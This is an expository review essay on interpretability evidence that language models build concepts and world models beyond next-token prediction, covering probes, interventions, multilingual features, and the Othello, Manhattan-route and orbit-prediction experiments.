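# Evidence That Language Models Do More Than Predict the Next Word: Representation, Generalisation, Reasoning and Introspection

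## What training on next-token prediction settles and what it leaves open

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around these networks. Most of the training consists of predicting the next piece of text across trillions of words, and some people conclude that predicting text is all the finished system does.

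The case against that conclusion rests on experiments. Researchers report that models use one internal state to represent many different wordings, apply some of their skills to new cases, work through intermediate steps before answering, and have limited access to their own internal states. How much these findings can add depends on what the training task already settles.

### Tokens and the loss

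The pieces of text are called tokens. A token can be a whole word, such as "apple", or part of one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which splits into "un", "believ" and "able". Developers derive the list of possible tokens from a body of text before training starts and do not change it afterwards. The network never receives letters, which explains why models have notoriously miscounted the r's in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word may reach a model as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the error is closer to a limit of perception than of reasoning.

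Next-token prediction is the task of assigning probabilities to the next token, given the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate it with the fragment "So long and thanks for". Their imaginary model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Training compares these numbers with the token that actually came next, using a score called the loss:

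$$L_t = -\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If the next token is "all", the loss (in natural logarithms) is −ln 0.44, about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The training program averages the loss over many positions, then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its computation, to lower that average. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it.

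The loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to the actual next token at each position. Two networks that assign the same probabilities get the same loss, even if they compute them differently.

A program generates text by picking a token according to the network's output probabilities, appending it to the input, and running the network again. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) reserves the name "bare-bones" language model for the network without this loop. The bare-bones model is a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution, and it does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system.

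### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) observes that this design has stayed much the same across most major models. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list that may contain hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, from 2020).

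Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can carry information from "class" to the position of "it", so the vector there reflects what "it" refers to. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own pattern of which positions it takes information from. In models that generate text, they can't take information from later positions. The other part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately.

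Both parts read the vector, compute something, and add the result back in rather than overwriting the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at each position the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, since layers affect one another only through what they add to it. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

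Activations are the numbers the network computes at a given layer and position while it processes an input. They change with every input, whereas the weights are fixed after training. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that corresponds to some property of the input or of the coming output. In the simplest case, researchers measure a feature by projecting the residual stream onto a fixed vector, and a large value means that the property is present. *Talking Heads* found that two language models write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, and that later layers read them from there. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

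Elhage and colleagues also analysed very small transformers trained on the same task and found that what they could learn depended on their number of layers. A transformer with no layers can learn only which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". With one attention layer, an earlier token can also change the probability of what follows the current one. With two attention layers, the network can develop induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever came after it. This works even for sequences that did not appear in training. These toy models had no multilayer perceptrons, so the results don't show how rich the computation in a large model is, but they do show that a network's computation cannot be inferred from its training objective alone.

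### Post-training

A network trained only on next-token prediction is a base model. It continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into two stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on examples of instructions with good responses, still using the next-token prediction loss. In preference alignment, people choose between two candidate responses, and the model trains, often by reinforcement learning, to produce the kind they prefer. Developers of reasoning models also use reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation.

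How far post-training departs from prediction is debatable. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) argues that instruction tuning and preference training change the model's target distribution, but that the loss developers report is still computed over tokens. This is clearly true of instruction tuning. Reinforcement learning is different because the reward applies to a whole response and the model need not match the next token of any existing text, so training no longer selects for matching a corpus, even though the model still produces tokens.

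### The word "just"

People who claim that language models are "just next-token predictors" often draw on a paper by Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, which called next-token prediction an "engineering fact" about what these systems do. Shanahan has since rejected the reductive reading. He had written that many tasks demanding intelligence can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, but would now write "cast as". He was asking when words like "belief" are apt for systems so unlike people, and he thinks they become more apt as developers add vision, tools and bodies.

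Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, offer two arguments against the claim that LLMs only predict the next token. One is that a thing's function is what someone designed or refined it to do. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy when the manufacturer added colours and moulds after children took to it. WD-40 is still a water displacer on this view, even though plenty of people use it as a lubricant, because its maker developed it to displace water and never reworked the basic product for anything else. Post-training makes an assistant like Play-Doh, because developers have optimised it to answer questions and give advice.

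This works for assistants but not for base models. Many experiments on internal representations use base models and small networks trained only on prediction.

Their other argument also applies to base models. A system trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, but that doesn't explain why the baseball system is bad at telling anyone how to whisk an egg. Explaining that requires knowing what each network has learned about how words, sentences and subjects relate to each other. They compare the claim that models "just" predict the next token to the view in biology that genes are the only units of selection, which described how organisms get assembled but missed much of how they are organised.

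*Deflating Deflationism*, which shares an author with that paper, calls next-token prediction on broad data a "maximally general description" that covers many different tasks. Completing "2 + 2 =" is arithmetic, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is logic. A network might complete them by matching surface patterns or by using a general procedure, and it would be predicting the next token either way. So we can't infer from the description whether the network will still succeed when the wording changes. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for mistaking the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does.

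A popular version of the reply, Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, compares the claim to saying that people are just reproducers because evolution selected for reproduction. Someone doing a sum is not thinking about offspring. The analogy supports the narrow point that a selection pressure and its product are different things, but it gives no reason to think that a given model has learned anything impressive. The essay's more useful evidence is a finding from Anthropic, which develops Claude, about how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This is literally next-token prediction, since a line break is a token. The researchers found that the model represents quantities such as the position in the line along curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by what amounts to rotating the curves.

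A model's training history does compete with a richer explanation in one case, when the model describes having experiences. *Deflating Deflationism* concedes that prediction plausibly explains in full how a model can produce such descriptions without having any experiences, because the training text is full of people describing theirs. The same worry applies to anything a model writes about itself, so experiments on introspection have to be designed to account for it.

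### Objective, output and computation

Much of the dispute over whether language models "just" predict the next word goes away once we specify what the claim is about. If it is about the training objective, it is true of base models but false of assistants, whose training has further stages. Even for base models, the objective settles more than it may seem to. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimising next-token loss is enough to produce a model whose text is statistically indistinguishable from its training text. This result is about text and holds for any computation that gets the loss low enough, so it leaves open which computation a model uses.

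The phrase "just a next-token predictor" accurately describes the output of both base models and assistants, because each run of the network ends in probabilities for one token. This does not imply that the internal states represent only single tokens. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, collects evidence of activation patterns that represent people, places and terms that take several tokens to write.

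Neither the training objective nor the output format implies that a language model computes only what the very next token requires, and there is good reason to expect that it computes more. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces the ways the loss can shape an activation. An activation at position 10, for example, affects the prediction of token 11, and the loss on that prediction trains it directly. Attention at position 50 can also read from position 10, so an error at position 50 sends a training signal back to what the network computed at position 10. The paper calls this second route pre-caching. The network also uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it helps at one position tends to appear at others, which the paper calls circuit sharing.

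The researchers tested this on a made-up task. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of whichever tokens most often followed the token "A" in the first half. While the network processes the random half, knowing that the previous token was "A" cannot help it predict the next one. A two-layer transformer still learned to represent whether the previous token was "A" during the random half. When the researchers blocked both pre-caching and circuit sharing, this representation became much weaker, and with pre-caching blocked the network could not learn the task at all. So training on next-token prediction alone can produce features that help predict later tokens. This toy task cannot show whether large models plan their sentences that way.

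### Behaviour, probes and interventions

If neither the objective nor the output settles what a network computes, researchers have to examine the network itself. They have three grades of evidence, and an example that Millière and Buckner discuss shows how these differ. A model is given the fragment "The keys to the cabinet". The verb should be "are", because the subject is "keys", but the nearest noun is the singular "cabinet".

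Behaviour is the weakest grade of evidence. One test compares the probabilities a model gives to "are" and "is" after a fragment such as "The keys to the cabinet". If "are" is more probable across many such fragments, the model is not simply matching the verb to the nearest noun. It could still be matching the verb to the first noun, which gives the right answer here but the wrong one for "Beside the keys, the cabinet". Better-chosen fragments rule out that shortcut and others like it, but behaviour cannot show which of the remaining procedures produced the answers.

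A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations. To test for the subject's number, a researcher would run the model on a few thousand fragments, record the activations after the last word, and label each record "singular" or "plural" according to the subject. The researcher would then train the probe on some of the records and test it on the rest. High accuracy on fragments whose two nouns differ in number shows that information about the subject's number is present at that point in the network, but not that the model uses it. The residual stream keeps what layers add to it unless a later layer removes it, so a probe may pick up information that plays no part in the choice of verb. Millière and Buckner therefore call such evidence "merely correlational". A powerful probe may also compute the subject's number itself from the words, so researchers prefer very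 simple probes.

The strongest grade of evidence comes from causal interventions, in which researchers change or remove an activation and check whether the output changes as predicted. In a 2022 study cited by Millière and Buckner, Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. This is good evidence that the model relied on that information, provided the damage is specific. Erasing almost anything from a network can make it worse at something, so researchers also need to check that removing an unrelated direction of the same size doesn't affect agreement.

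Researchers can also push a model towards a concept instead of erasing the concept from its activations. For example, they can average the activations over many fragments with singular subjects, do the same for plural ones, and subtract the plural average from the singular one. The difference is a steering vector, which represents the concept and is added to the activations. Adding it while the model processes "The keys to the cabinet" should raise the probability of "is". This is a sharper test than erasure because researchers predict which way the output will move, and random damage would rarely move it that way. But a hard enough push can also force activations into a range that ordinary text never produces, and the result then shows what the network can be made to do, which may not be what it does normally. A safer variant is to copy the activations from a run on "The key to the cabinet"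 into a run on "The keys to the cabinet", so that the inserted values are at least ones the network produces by itself.

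## Coarse-grained representations of concepts

In the fragment about the keys and the cabinet, the right verb would still be "are" if the subject were "letters" or "elephants". A network with one feature for plural subjects can treat them all alike. Such a feature is a coarse-grained representation, an internal state that many inputs share and that keeps some distinctions while dropping others. The function f from inputs to internal states is many-to-one, meaning f(x₁) = f(x₂) for some x₁ ≠ x₂.

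Whole activation vectors almost never fit this definition, because the residual stream tends to contain information about the exact words. Single features can fit it, at least roughly. For example, the plural feature may have about the same value for "keys" and "elephants", while the vectors for the two words differ along other directions.

A coarse-grained representation need not be vague. "Tall" is vague because it has borderline cases, but the division of whole numbers into odd and even is coarse and has none. Every many-to-one mapping loses information, since the exact input can't be recovered from the output. Static on a phone line also loses information but doesn't group anything, so losing information isn't enough to make a representation coarse-grained. Lossy file formats are closer to coarse-graining, because their designers choose what to lose. Princeton's *I am, myself, a lossy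 compression* gives the example of MP3, which discards frequencies outside human hearing. A coarse representation also need not be abstract. Sorting words by their first letter is coarse, but the words in each group share only a surface feature. An abstract representation picks out something that its members have in common despite looking different, such as being a word for something small.

Many different texts lead a model to predict "the", so even its output groups inputs. Coarse-graining alone is therefore weak evidence that a model represents concepts. The strength of the evidence depends on which distinctions the model's internal states keep and whether the model uses them.

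### Counting what a grouping keeps

Take eight equally likely animals: robin, sparrow, ostrich, emu, mouse, hamster, horse and cow. Identifying one of them takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, or three yes-or-no questions. Now sort them into four birds and four mammals. Someone who knows only the group still needs 2 bits to find the animal, so the grouping keeps 1 bit:

$$I(X;C) = H(X) - H(X \mid C) = 3 - 2 = 1$$

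Here X is the animal, C is its group, H is the uncertainty in bits, and I(X;C) is the mutual information, which is how much knowing the group reduces uncertainty about the animal.

Sorting the same animals into small and large also keeps 1 bit. The first grouping always shows whether an animal lays eggs, but the second doesn't help, since each size group contains two birds and two mammals. So to judge how good a representation is, we need to know what information it keeps as well as how many bits.

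The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, turns this into a quantity to minimise:

$$F_\beta = I(X;C) - \beta\, I(C;U)$$

U is whatever the representation should be informative about, and β sets how much weight that information gets. If U is whether the animal lays eggs, then putting all eight animals in one group scores 0, sorting them by size scores 1, keeping them all separate scores 3 − β, and sorting them into birds and mammals scores 1 − β. Once β is above 1, sorting into birds and mammals has the lowest, and therefore best, score of the four. Keeping the animals separate would preserve 2 more bits, but those bits don't help predict whether an animal lays eggs.

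### Human categories and model embeddings

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani and colleagues, 2026) compares human categories with those in more than 40 language models. The human data come from classic psychology experiments, two by Eleanor Rosch (1973 and 1975) and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978). The data cover more than 900 words, mostly concrete nouns, and include each word's category and ratings of how typical the word is of that category.

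For each word, the researchers took an embedding, a vector that represents the word. They used static embeddings, which a model looks up before its first layer, and contextual embeddings, which are activations at later layers while the model processes a sentence such as "This is a robin." They then grouped the vectors into K clusters using k-means, which assigns each vector to the cluster with the nearest average. They compared the clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

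The models scored about 0.55 on average, so their clusters match human category boundaries fairly well. The researchers took each model's score from the layer that agreed best with the human categories, which somewhat inflates the average. Static embeddings score much lower, with those of Qwen1.5-72B scoring between 0.02 and 0.03 on the three datasets. In a model like this one, the layers seem to build most of the category structure, although Shani and colleagues describe them as amplifying structure that the static embeddings already contain.

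The researchers also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 training checkpoints. Agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps. It then improved slowly, while the best agreement shifted from a layer near the end of the network to one closer to the middle.

Models do much worse within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and the researchers tested whether the vector for "robin" is also closer to the one for "bird". They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model from 2018, reached 0.38, 0.28 and 0.25 on the three datasets with static embeddings. Most of the newer and larger models stayed below 0.2. BERT-large's correlations fell to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03 at the layer that best separated the categories.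 Some of the words are ambiguous ("bat" is an animal and a piece of sports equipment), which could make the comparison less accurate, but most have only one or two senses.

Surprisingly, BERT-large scored 0.60 on category boundaries, as good as or better than decoders a hundred times its size. BERT is an encoder, so it can use the words on both sides of a position, whereas decoders such as GPT and Llama use only what came before. Encoders kept their lead when the researchers compared model families with matched training data. Word2Vec and GloVe, which date from 2013 and 2014 and give each word one fixed vector, came close to the best layers of modern models.

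*From Tokens to Thoughts* suggests that understanding and generating language may need different mechanisms, which is a lot to infer from one kind of measurement. A decoder's activations at "robin" in "This is a robin." help predict what comes next, which is a full stop. Decoders are also at a disadvantage with words that span several tokens, because the vector for the first token cannot contain information about the later ones, and the researchers averaged the vectors of all the tokens. They also tried using only the last token, but found averaging more consistent. BERT also learned mainly by predicting words, in its case words hidden in the middle of a text, so its good match with human categories is no evidence that predicting words cannot produce such categories.

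### Does stronger compression make a representation poorer?

The most quoted claim in *From Tokens to Thoughts* is that language models compress more aggressively than people do, at the cost of meaning. It rests on a variant of the information bottleneck:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c} |C_c|\,\sigma_c^2$$

The first term is the number of bits the grouping keeps. The second is the distortion, which is the variance σ² of each cluster's vectors around their average, weighted by the number of items in the cluster, |C_c|. A lower total is better. Suppose the eight animals have a variance of 4 taken together and 1.5 within each group of four, and β is 1, the value the researchers used. One big group scores 0 + 4 = 4, eight separate animals score 3 + 0 = 3, and the two groups score 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, the best of the three.

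The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories for every number of clusters the researchers tried. They conclude that models are biased towards statistical efficiency, while people keep "inefficient" categories that help with flexible reasoning.

This formula replaces I(C;U) with distance between vectors, which creates a problem for the comparison. A list of human categories contains no vectors, so the variance has to be computed from some embedding. K-means is designed to make variance within clusters small, so if the two groupings share an embedding, k-means clusters will nearly always have less variance than a grouping someone chose for other reasons, such as a zoologist's taxonomy. The formula also adds bits to squared distances, so the result at β = 1 depends on the scale of the vectors.

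Human categories do well when measured by how much they tell a listener. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) studied how languages divide up colours. It measured how much words convey about the colour a speaker has in mind, and modelled perception with CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances match the differences people see. Across languages, colour vocabularies convey nearly as much about the colour as any vocabulary could with the same number of bits. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the approach to other kinds of words and finds that efficient systems reproduce aspects of the order in which languages are thought to acquire animal names. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that human categories are inefficient in general.

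Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, applied the colour measure to 39 language models. Each model named 330 colour chips using fourteen English colour words. Most prompts gave the colour as red, green and blue values, though some models also saw images. Gemini 2.0 and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B named the chips much as English speakers do. Many others did badly, including base models trained on vast amounts of English. The kind of training text may help explain the difference. Olmo 2 32B's match with English barely improved during the first stage of training, on up to 6 trillion tokens, then jumped within 1,000 steps of a second stage on curated text that included examples of instructions. The model was still predicting tokens in the second stage, so the jump came from the change in text rather than a change in task.

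A model could match English closely by imitating it, so the researchers ran a second experiment with made-up words. They gave a model colours as numbers, randomly paired with words such as "tovo" and "feglu", and called the numbers "features" without mentioning colour. The model then labelled all 330 chips, and a sample of its answers became the examples for a fresh run. Repeating this many times shows which groupings a learner tends to impose when it has to generalise from few examples. In a 2013 study by Xu, Dowman and Griffiths, people who did the same task turned random labels into systems that resembled real languages.

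All four models in this experiment moved close to the efficiency limit after roughly four rounds. Gemini 2.0 developed systems that varied as much in complexity as those of human languages, while Gemma, Llama and Qwen settled on simpler ones. Nearby colours have similar numbers, but two checks suggest that Gemini did more than group similar numbers. Its systems became less efficient when the researchers shifted the labels around the range of hues, and they were more efficient than those of a simple clustering algorithm. The shift test was less conclusive for the other three models.

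These experiments measure only behaviour, so they don't show what the models represent internally. One result suggests that the grouping is narrower than it looks. When Imel and Zaslavsky gave the four best models the same colours in CIELAB coordinates, the models became much worse at naming them in English. A model that mapped both notations to one representation of red should have named the colours well in either.

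The colour results also help explain when a more compressed representation is poorer. The simple systems of Llama and Qwen are nearly as efficient as possible for their complexity, but they convey less about the colour. A language with three colour words can be perfectly efficient and still be useless for ordering paint, though it may be just right for another purpose.

Nobody has shown a comparable loss for the clusters in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. Across 13 instruction-tuned models, the paper found no significant correlation between the score 𝓛 and results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (r = −0.20). Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the models with the most efficient clusters (Llama 3.1 8B) and the least efficient (Gemma 2 9B) both did well, scoring 68% and 72%. The weak match on typicality is better evidence that something is missing,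 although it shows only that typicality has little effect on the overall distance between vectors.

### From similarity to use

Similarity between embeddings is weaker evidence than it looks because it adds up agreement over all directions in a vector. Two words may be close because they have similar grammar or are equally common. Conversely, a property the model relies on, perhaps typicality, may take up so few directions that it hardly affects the total.

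Clustering adds another difficulty, because k-means returns as many clusters as the researcher asks for, and a dense region of embeddings need not correspond to an idea. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines a claim that language models' metaphors about time fall into two clusters. The embeddings here represent finished texts rather than a model's internal states, but the difficulty is the same. Every clustering method the researchers tried found more than two clusters. When a language model instead labelled 750 metaphors by what they compare time to, one comparison dominated and many others were less common.

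*Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports more positive results. Its clusters of static embeddings reflect many properties of words, including whether a word is taboo. Nine clusters also passed the statistical test for iconicity, the resemblance between a word's form and its meaning, but on inspection none clearly captured it. A cluster can therefore be statistically related to a property without representing it.

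Even a cluster that matches a human category perfectly is only correlational evidence, as is a successful probe. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) uses interventions to study statements about kinds, such as "birds lay eggs", which people accept even though male birds don't. Models may agree with people about such statements for different reasons, so the study shifts a model's internal states along the direction for a given factor and tests whether the model's judgement changes as that factor predicts.

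### Features shared across languages

The best evidence that a model uses a coarse-grained concept comes from features that work in several languages. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence 'The opposite of "small" is' in English, French and Chinese. They trained an easier-to-interpret replacement for the model's multilayer perceptrons, made of 30 million features, only a few of which are active on any input. They used it to trace which features led to the answer, then tested their account by intervening on Haiku itself.

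According to this account, one group of features represents smallness, whether the word is "small", "petit" or "小", and another represents the request for an opposite. Together they activate features for largeness, while separate features represent the language and lead the model to output the word for "large" in that language. So the model's representation of the concept leaves out the language.

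Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three prompts. These counts cover only those groups, so they don't show how much of the whole model is shared across languages.

The interventions are more convincing than the counts. In one, the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt. Haiku then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was prompted in. In another, they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, again from an English prompt, and Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. When they swapped the features that track the language, Haiku gave an answer with the same meaning in the new language.

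In the first intervention, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their normal activation, and the answer changed only at about four times normal. This leaves some doubt about how the model works at normal activation. But a crude disturbance seems unlikely to produce a sensible synonym in three languages, including two that the inserted features did not come from. If the model had a separate circuit for each language, features from an English prompt should not have had this effect on a Chinese one.

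One sentence could be a special case, so Lindsey and colleagues also compared the features active on paragraphs about many topics with those active on their translations. For each pair, they divided the number of features active in both texts by the number active in either, and used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. English is still privileged, since the features for largeness often promote "large" and "big" more strongly than words in other languages.

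The researchers chose the detailed circuits from cases where their method worked. They say it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. It missed part of this circuit because the "opposite" features act partly by changing which tokens attention heads attend to. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) provides independent support from models trained for that study on different mixtures of languages. It also found nearly identical representations across languages, with language-specific processing in later layers, where intervening on a few features could change the output language.

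A model that shares features across languages can still perform better in one language than another. *Bridging the Language Gap*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, starts from the observation that a model can answer a question that requires several facts when asked in English, but fail when asked the same question in another language. The model may have the knowledge but be unable to retrieve it from the other language. Access to a representation can therefore depend on the language of the question, even if the representation itself is independent of language, as it is in the cases researchers have traced.

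## Representations of a situation, and whether the model uses them

A model can represent a concept like smallness and still lose track of a story, because following a story also requires keeping track of the current situation. After "Anna put her keys in the drawer, moved them to her coat pocket and closed the drawer", the keys are in the pocket, and the next sentence could put them somewhere else. A world model is an internal state that represents the current situation in some domain and changes when the situation changes.

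A store of facts is not a world model in this sense. A network may store the fact that keys open locks, but that fact stays the same whatever Anna does. Local rules of thumb are harder to tell apart from a world model because they often give the same answers. The rule "name the last place mentioned" gives the right location for the keys if the sentence stops at "pocket", but the wrong one if the sentence goes on to say that Anna closes the drawer.

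More formally, a world model assigns a state φ(x) to each text x, and what can happen next depends only on that state. If two texts lead to the same situation, then φ(x₁) = φ(x₂). So the state keeps the outcome of events but not their order.

### The Othello board

The best-known search for a world model inside a network uses the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show the colour of the disc on each square.

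Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on such lists. It had one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can move, and learned to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check that the model had not just memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one particular move of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

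They then trained probes to read off whether each square was black, white or empty. Simple linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best point in the network. A powerful probe may work out the board by itself, but the same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so the lower error rate must be mostly due to the network's training.

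To test whether the network used this information, the researchers edited it. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for a chosen square changed to a different colour. They repeated the edit in successive layers, because later layers otherwise tend to restore the original board. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most probable moves, counting both wrong moves and missing ones. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another thousand cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and errors still fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorised sequences of moves would not help in these cases, since no legal sequence leads to such a board.

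The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. These were up to 99.6% accurate, while linear probes for black and white reached about 75%. The rules are the same for both players, so the network can reuse one computation if it represents discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The "mine" direction then corresponds to black discs at one move and white discs at the next, so a linear probe for black performs poorly.

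This also made editing much simpler. Adding the "mine" vector to the residual stream was enough to change a disc's owner, and left an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the "empty" vector could remove a disc. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the finding beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, they trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and report that the models learned very similar board features.

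At each move, the network has to work out the board from the list of moves within its eight layers. It can't update the previous board as a person would, because a board that it finishes computing in a late layer at move 20 is not available to the early layers at move 21. Researchers who later traced individual neurons found that the network seems to work out the board with a large collection of local rules. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, and it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The neuron responds whoever owns those discs, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. The rule also doesn't carry over to other parts of the board. The researchers could not rule out that the network also has a more compact procedure.

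Rules of thumb can therefore produce a world model. Many crude rules contribute to a single representation of the board, which the network uses to choose moves. But the network may not always need this representation. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often computes the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the full board. As the board fills up, most empty squares become legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. Editing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, which suggests that the network uses both the representation and simpler cues.

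### Two routes to the same place

Legal moves alone are weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns take so long to fill.

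A program that predicted exactly which tokens are valid in every position would have recovered the whole structure of the game. Being almost always right doesn't mean having almost all of the structure, since two situations may differ only in what can happen many moves later. The researchers therefore tested longer continuations. Let q(s) be the situation that a sequence s leads to, and L(s) the set of continuations that the model allows after s. A model with the right world model satisfies

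$$q(s_1) = q(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; L(s_1) = L(s_2)$$

and if the situations differ, the model should also allow the continuations that are possible in one and impossible in the other. The paper calls the first requirement compression and the second distinction.

They applied this to routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". They trained one transformer on the shortest routes, one on the shortest routes after randomly altering the street lengths, and one on random walks. The shortest-route model found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of starting points and destinations.

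| Training routes | Valid next turn | Probe finds current intersection | Compression (out of 1) | Distinction, recall (out of 1) | Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The first two models do very well on valid turns and on the probe, but they fail after a few detours. A model may therefore be unable to find a route after an unexpected turn, even if a probe finds the right intersection nine times out of ten.

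The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could, but it still had to add streets that pointed in impossible directions or crossed over other streets. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random mistakes inserted at the model's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random mistakes don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

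The strange map, however, comes from the model that handles detours well. Even with half its turns replaced by random valid ones, 97% of its routes were valid. The compression test is also strict, because a pair of routes scores zero if the model allows even one continuation after one route but not after the other. The map and the compression score show that the model's knowledge of Manhattan is inconsistent, but the model can still handle most detours.

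Vafa and colleagues also tested two of the original Othello networks. The one trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, and continued to play legal moves after detours. The other, trained on tournament games, failed to treat most pairs of openings that lead to the same board as equivalent, and failed to keep playing legal moves once the researchers introduced detours. Yet probes in the original experiments had read about 90% of squares correctly from this network too.

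In both Othello and Manhattan, random training data produced a better world model, which makes sense because good players and efficient drivers never enter many of the situations that random sequences reach. The Othello tournament dataset was also far smaller, at about 140,000 games, so variety may not fully explain the difference.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

The same situation can support more than one world model. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton explained them by a force that is proportional to both masses and weakens with the square of the distance. This force also accounts for falling apples and tides.

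Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, including in systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a few examples in which the correct output was the force on a planet. If the model had already learned something like Newton's law, those examples should have been enough for it to predict other forces.

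The model's predictions were poor. The researchers also used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law of gravity that best described those predictions. The resulting formula looked nothing like Newton's and changed depending on which part of the data they used. They conclude that the model had learned piecemeal rules of thumb.

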